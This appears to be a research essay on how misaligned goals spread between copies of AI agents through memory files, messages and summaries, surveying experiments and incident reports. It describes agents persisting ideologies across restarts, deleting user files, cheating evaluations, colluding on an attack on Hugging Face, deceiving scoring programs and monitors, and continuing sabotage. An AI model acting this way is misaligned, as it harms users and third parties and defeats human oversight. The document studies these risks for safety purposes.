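*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents who adopt them to spread them to other agents. Examples included concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers used an automated search to find messages that spread well, so their results show what can spread, but not how often such ideas arise on their own.

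In one setting, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. One of them started with the ideology in its instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the software warned the other five that their context was about to be wiped and let them write one last time in the memory files they would pass on to their later selves. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, for clear advocacy of the ideology.

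Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the concern for whales readily. In one run they wrote code for translating whale calls and made plans to contact whale researchers. The ideology of AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that had adopted the ideology changed files so that it would survive a restart, and in one of 20 trials they tried to send commands to the cloud service that hosted them.

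These teams give only weak evidence of spread from copy to copy, because the first agent could keep messaging everyone. When the first agent could message only one teammate, and that teammate had to persuade the others, infection rates were low.

The other setting tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then the software wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. One file contained the agent's persona and standing instructions. The agent could edit this file, and the software loaded it into the system prompt at the start of every session. Each infected agent then met fresh agents, and the process repeated.

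If a share p of meetings between infected and uninfected agents leads to infection, the idea spreads when each infected agent meets more than 1/p uninfected ones. In tests of messages that asked for a specific action, agents with the message in their persona file infected 55% of their partners, so each would need to meet about two uninfected agents for the message to spread. Agents that had saved it in another file infected 17%, so each would need to meet about six. Agents in this second group usually did not try to spread the message, probably because it was not in their context when they started.

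Harmless ideologies spread along chains of Claude Haiku 4.5, but no harmful ones did. However, a message that led agents to delete a user's files did spread among the same copies, because it presented the deletion as useful. A message requesting secret data failed with Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every action message, even when the researchers put one in the agent's own persona file. It removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not necessarily safer. The comparison is rough because the search tuned the messages to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and other models might be more vulnerable to messages tuned to them.

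### The message keeps spreading while the ideology fades

Papadopoulos and colleagues also followed ideological messages over ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, even if the original ideology was gone. Separately, they asked the infected agents questions designed to reveal the ideology and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains, the infection rate held steady while the ideology score fell.

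One message began as a call for AI rights and ended as a promise to treat other agents as real, with no mention of rights. Another began with American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' processor type and operating system. The later copies were still recruiting, but for something very different from what the first copy had promoted.

The researchers identify two causes. Every new agent came with a default persona file describing a helpful assistant, and many agents added the message to this file instead of overwriting it, so the ideology blended with the default persona. Each agent also retold the message in its own words, which tended to make it more acceptable to agents. Both causes act again at every hop, much as the prior does in Griffiths and Kalish's model. But some of the change comes from the persona file rather than the weights, so a different default file might shift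 the ideology in a different direction.

Selection kept the instruction to spread from fading in the same way. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, every learner teaches the next one. In this experiment, an agent that dropped the instruction had no successors, and only infected agents were carried forward. An agent that kept the instruction but lost the ideology still had successors. The argument that ambitious goals promote their own spread relies on similar selection, since a copy with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

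When agents copied the message word for word, the ideology mostly survived all ten hops. Exact copying corresponds to the last row of the table above, where perfectly accurate notes preserve the first copy's belief forever. Because nothing is retold, a shared file that copies of the model load unchanged could preserve drift much longer than conversation would.

When the ideology fades, a copy late in the chain may answer questions about it almost as a fresh copy would but still spend its time recruiting other agents.

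### A short warning, and a search for real cases

What an agent was doing also affected how action messages spread. Agents without a task or a defined persona were the easiest to infect. A programming task protected the group mainly by distracting infected agents, which then failed to pass the message on. Agents trusted the messages less when the prompt described the contact as taking place on a social network.

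The strongest protection was a short paragraph in the persona file that warned the agent about self-spreading ideas and told it to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action messages almost completely. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the message. The researchers then ran their search against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested more than 150 messages, but none got past the first hop.

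The warning works because these messages contain explicit instructions to spread them. It would probably do little against the false lesson in the shop's notebook, "Rerun until it passes", which contains no such instruction.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for cases outside the laboratory by searching posts made up to 18 March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They removed one large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts. A keyword search reduced these to about 35,000, and a language model picked out roughly 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to spread an idea in this way. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

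They found many attempts to spread ideas but no confirmed spread from agent to agent. In almost every group of similar posts, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and the activity died out soon after those accounts stopped. For example, seven accounts that posted at regular intervals drove a campaign to promote one forum. A few other agents followed the campaign's instruction to repost, but no one seems to have picked it up from them.

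A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to being an exception. Posts about it continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but it was also popular with people, who may have told their agents to post about it. Agents other than the main promoter wrote fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions.

The search could find only ideas whose text openly asked for copying or resembled text that did, and it covered one site over a few months. It provides little evidence about quieter changes in belief or about the private notes of agents working for the same company. But its result matches that of a test on the researchers' own imitation of the site, where messages alone failed to spread. The only version with some success relied partly on a harmful program that overwrote the agents' files.

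### Influence that neither copy notices

A warning can't help an agent when nothing it reads looks suspicious. In Hsu and colleagues' chains, only 4.9% of the reasons written by the first agents repeated a claim from the comments, yet the stance still moved by 0.147 among the rest. The reasons had a more negative tone, but a reviewer looking for borrowed claims would have found nothing wrong with most of them.

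One model can influence another through text that seems unrelated to the subject. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from another model's lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A teacher model told to love cats, for instance, continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although its training data never mentioned them.

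This could affect copies whose developer trains the next version on their logs. Even if the developer removed every statement of a drifted belief from the logs, the next version could still pick up a trace of it. The size of the risk depends on how robust the effect is, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and was usually strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

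The effect also depended on using the same system prompt to train and test the student. In one case, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt but only 13% without a prompt, compared with 9% before training. These results come from small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies to those models.

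How the teacher acquires its preference may also matter. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that the effect is unreliable across preferences, models and training methods. But when the researchers added the preference directly to the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it in a prompt, it transferred far more reliably, and even specific phrases could pass to the student. Experiments with prompted teachers may therefore underestimate what a more deeply changed model could pass on.

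Hidden influence can also spread without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour a particular number, which happened to make the model more likely to name a certain animal. Each copy then talked to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal and afterwards asked every copy for its favourite animal.

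The preference reached the later copies in weaker form. In the test with lions, the first copy named lions about 20 times as often as copies in chains that discussed random numbers, the second about six times as often, and the last about twice as often. The comparison is with random numbers because discussing any number changed the copies' answers. The effect was still statistically clear at the third copy for nearly all of the ten animals tested, but at the last copy for only three.

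These links between numbers and preferences differ from model to model, so a number that influences one model may not affect another. A chain of copies is therefore more susceptible to this influence than a chain of different models. The effect on honesty was small, however. When Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers linked to more or less truthful answers, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first copy and 0.4 points for the third.

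## Whether drift could spread across a whole deployment

Planted ideologies often faded as agents retold them, but a copy that cares whether its goal survives has a reason to keep that goal from fading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that such goals could spread through a whole deployment, meaning all the copies of a model that a developer is running. In that case, the model would pass safety tests as a fresh copy but later work against its developer in most sessions.

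### From a rare goal to a common one

Mallen considers a model that behaves as intended in almost every situation. In an unusual one, such as a very ambitious task with large resources, one copy might adopt a misaligned goal, meaning one the developer did not intend. In Mallen's example, some copies dislike how their developer treats AI systems. Most do nothing important about it, but occasionally one writes a note in shared memory to make later copies care more about it. As these notes accumulate, a mild dislike could become a lasting aim that leads copies to act secretly against the developer.

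Long-term goals are especially likely to spread in this way. A copy with a goal that will take years has to rely on later copies to achieve it, while a copy whose only goal is to finish its task gains nothing by influencing later sessions. Mallen considers many long-term goals dangerous.

Drift could spread across a deployment through shared memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving one copy a harmful goal that it could not act on in its own session. A second copy, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then read the first copy's memory in a session where the harmful action was possible. Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the first copy saved the goal and the second acted on it in 58% of runs. Some of the prompts hinted that the goal should carry over to later sessions, so the more informative test is a weaker version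 in which the prompt described only what the first copy cared about. The goal still carried over in 18% of those runs. It never did when the researchers left the goal out of the first prompt. The experiment shows that memory can carry such a goal between copies, but not that copies often adopt one.

Testing before release could easily miss the problem. Suppose fresh copies adopt the goal by themselves in a share u of sessions, and each copy that has it passes it to an average of R copies in the next round. While the share x of copies with the goal is small,

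x(n+1) = u + R · x(n)

If u is 0.01%, the share develops like this:

| Copies influenced by each copy with the goal (R) | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1.1 | 0.16% | 12% | Most copies may have it |

A developer that tests 10,000 fresh sessions has a 37% chance of never seeing the goal. Even a perfect estimate of u would not reveal R, which determines whether the goal stays rare. Auditors could try to measure R with an invented memory, but Mallen doubts they could reproduce a real one. The contents of a real memory would depend on which notes earlier copies had kept over a very long period of use.

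Mallen also expects this danger to arise in less capable models than deceptive alignment would. A deceptively aligned model has a hidden goal from the start and has to conceal it throughout testing, which isn't necessary when the goal first appears during deployment.

### The case against

In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (Redwood Research, 2026), Mallen calls spread the most plausible way for current models to turn consistently against their developers, but "still quite unlikely right now". Mallen thinks it unlikely because current models are unreliable and not good enough at stealth and long-term planning.

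Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers the same risk for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff used widely as an autonomous agent. It argues that a copy would have to spread its goal through code, internal messages or online posts, and that automated monitors or employees read much of this text. If the same unusual text reached hundreds of copies within a few days, somebody would probably notice. A first attempt would also probably fail or cause obvious misbehaviour, which would alert the company. Anthropic accepts that copies might find an unmonitored channel or write text that monitors cannot interpret, but considers this risk low for Mythos Preview.

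Drift that spreads widely is hard to hide. If each copy that reads the text has a 1% chance of triggering a report, the chance of at least one report is about 10% after ten readers and 95% after 300. However, this assumes that the chances are independent. If the monitor is bad at detecting this kind of text, it may miss all 300 cases.

Mallen points out that the model was not badly misaligned at the start, so a developer can also delete the memory, return to the original weights, or assign copies that can't read the memory to monitor those that can. These remedies assume that someone notices the problem and that a fresh copy would not develop it again.

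Anthropic concludes that the overall risk from Mythos Preview is "very low, but higher than for previous models". That conclusion allows for bad behaviour that appears only in some contexts and that testing missed, but does not consider whether such behaviour could then spread. None of the six routes to harm that Anthropic analyses is about spread between copies. Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the model but objects to this omission. Mallen proposes adding a route for spread and asking whether the model's motives would stay stable throughout the deployment.

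According to Mallen, four other developers did not discuss spread during deployment in their safety documents for Gemini 3.1 (Google DeepMind), Grok 4.1 (xAI), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) and Muse Spark (Meta).

Mallen expects better planning and stealth to soon remove the main barrier to a goal spreading between copies, and doubts that the other obvious arguments against spread will be enough. The fact that a developer's earlier models never spread a goal in this way is weak evidence about a more capable successor. The developer might also expect the first attempts to be clumsy and easy to catch, but Mallen replies that a copy with no good opportunity may not try, so the attempts that do occur could be concentrated where they can succeed.

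Another Redwood Research post discusses whether Anthropic's tests would have exposed coherent misaligned goals if Mythos Preview had them. It, too, says that models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Grok's "MechaHitler" posts

Public discussion of spread often refers to three incidents. In each, it is hard to tell whether the behaviour spread between copies (a high R) or arose separately in each copy (a high u). Deleting shared text would help only if the behaviour spread between copies.

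In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research cites this as an example of a character trait spreading during deployment. Grok could read posts on X, including its own earlier ones, so some copies could have picked up the persona from what other copies had posted.

xAI gave a simpler explanation that month. The company blamed a code update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These made Grok too ready to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Faulty instructions reach every copy at once, so they could explain the behaviour even if no copy influenced another.

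Grok's own posts may still have helped spread the name. To find out, xAI could have run copies with the same instructions but hidden Grok's earlier posts from half of them. The way the episode ended doesn't show whether the posts mattered, because xAI removed both the instructions and many of the posts. The incident is therefore weak evidence that beliefs spread from copy to copy, though it is good evidence that one faulty prompt can affect a whole deployment.

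### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Copies of a model communicated with each other in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a Redwood Research employee investigated the incident for METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on this investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

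The agents mostly spread information. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had already been leaving notes for each other during training in May, when OpenAI gave them tasks that should have been impossible.

Agents also passed on at least one false belief, that the scoring program would read their work logs and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not built such a check. One agent told a newcomer about it in a file of research notes, and hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to deceive it. But the test's instructions also said that other methods would fail, and agents had read about the check in a paper on the test. They could therefore have made the same mistake without any contact, and the messages may only have reinforced it.

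METR's account supports Anderson's view that the willingness to cheat mostly came before the contact. The agents that found the message board had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. These agents had largely selected themselves, so fresh copies would not necessarily join at the same rate.

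Contact with other agents changed what the agents were willing to do. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and "recruiters" pressured agents to volunteer. Agents still recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might partly explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate the training.

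The agents in the incident were trying to get a passing score, which is not the kind of long-term goal that worries Mallen. In the cases METR examined, their stated reason for tampering with records was always to deceive the scoring program, not people. Nobody has tested whether their willingness to join such an attack would have carried over to other work.

It does, however, weaken parts of the case against spread. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using a message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so detecting the channel did not by itself halt the evaluation. Resets also had a limited effect, because they could return an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board.

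METR had too many logs to read by hand, so it relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful code change under an innocent description, and the reviewing copy did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A monitor that reads drifted copies' reasoning may therefore come to accept that reasoning.

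### A false assumption that survived summaries

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge and internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

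Information also passed between runs here when later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left in public. A faulty prompt contributed to the misbehavior in some runs by leading agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a simulated character. Its context filled up several times, and the summaries that replaced it used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. This looks like a false belief passed from one context to the next.

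Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation for the Institute. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, replaced the misleading words, and made up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let copies continue from the new summary in a simulation without internet access. With all 16 edits, all 25 copies of Mythos 5 continued the attack. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, three of 25 copies still did.

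The inherited assumption was therefore not necessary for the attack. As they worked, copies that started from the corrected summary also became more likely to return to it and say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. However, every copy took over a job in which the attack was already under way, so each may have been continuing an inherited course of action, as some agents did in the fund simulation.

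Asking the copies what they believed would have been misleading. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it kept attacking just as often. Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although its size depended on the question. Only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly attacked despite correctly answering whether the maintainer was real.

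Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the task continue. Anthropic found a similar bias in several other incidents, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The same error in separate incidents suggests that the copies share a disposition, which would reappear even if the developer deleted every summary.

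### Tests that begin after something has gone wrong

In a continuation evaluation, researchers start a fresh copy partway through a task, with its context filled with a record of harmful actions it appears to have taken, and see whether it continues, corrects or reports them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this is a demanding test. A model with good values should always stop and correct the earlier actions, even if it briefly went wrong. A misaligned model could pass every time only if it reliably distinguished planted records from its own misconduct and exposed only the planted ones.

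UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a test of this kind, run before the July incident. In 297 scenarios, copies worked as research agents inside an AI company. For the continuation test, another model wrote records of an attempt to sabotage the research. The Institute cut these records off at various points and had the tested copy continue from there.

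| Model | Sabotaged research unprompted | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary test would have found no difference between these models. Three of them would sometimes continue misconduct they did not start, which is the kind of weakness Mallen's argument depends on. But a 7% rate does not mean that sabotage would spread. At that rate, it would keep going only if each sabotaged project passed to more than 14 fresh copies on average, each copy that continued the sabotage left the same problem for others, and none of the other 93% stopped it.

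Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had judged the risk of spread to be low partly because of this model's limited care and strategic skill. The result somewhat weakens that judgement but doesn't refute it, since hiding sabotage within one task is easier than coordinating many copies.

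In November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published a broader test based on the July incident. In 100 simulated hacking challenges, each copy started from a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The researchers counted how often it went on to attack people or projects outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
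| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These copies inherited failures rather than misconduct, so the test is better evidence of how often an attack starts (u) than of how readily one copy continues another's (R). The test had no comparison group of copies that started without the failures, so it is unclear how much the summary contributed. A low attack rate is not always reassuring. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

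Models may behave better when they recognise a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its values. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often, so their lower rates could reflect either better values or better recognition of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

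Planted records also pose a difficulty because a model that notices it did not write them may treat the situation as a test. When asked, all four models in the earlier study could reliably tell the study's scenarios from real use.

These two evaluations also stop after one handover. A developer could estimate R by giving the tested copy's notes, code and messages to more fresh copies and counting how many continue the misconduct, correct it or report it. Other copies should start from a version of the same record without any misconduct, because Mythos 5 often began an attack it had not inherited.
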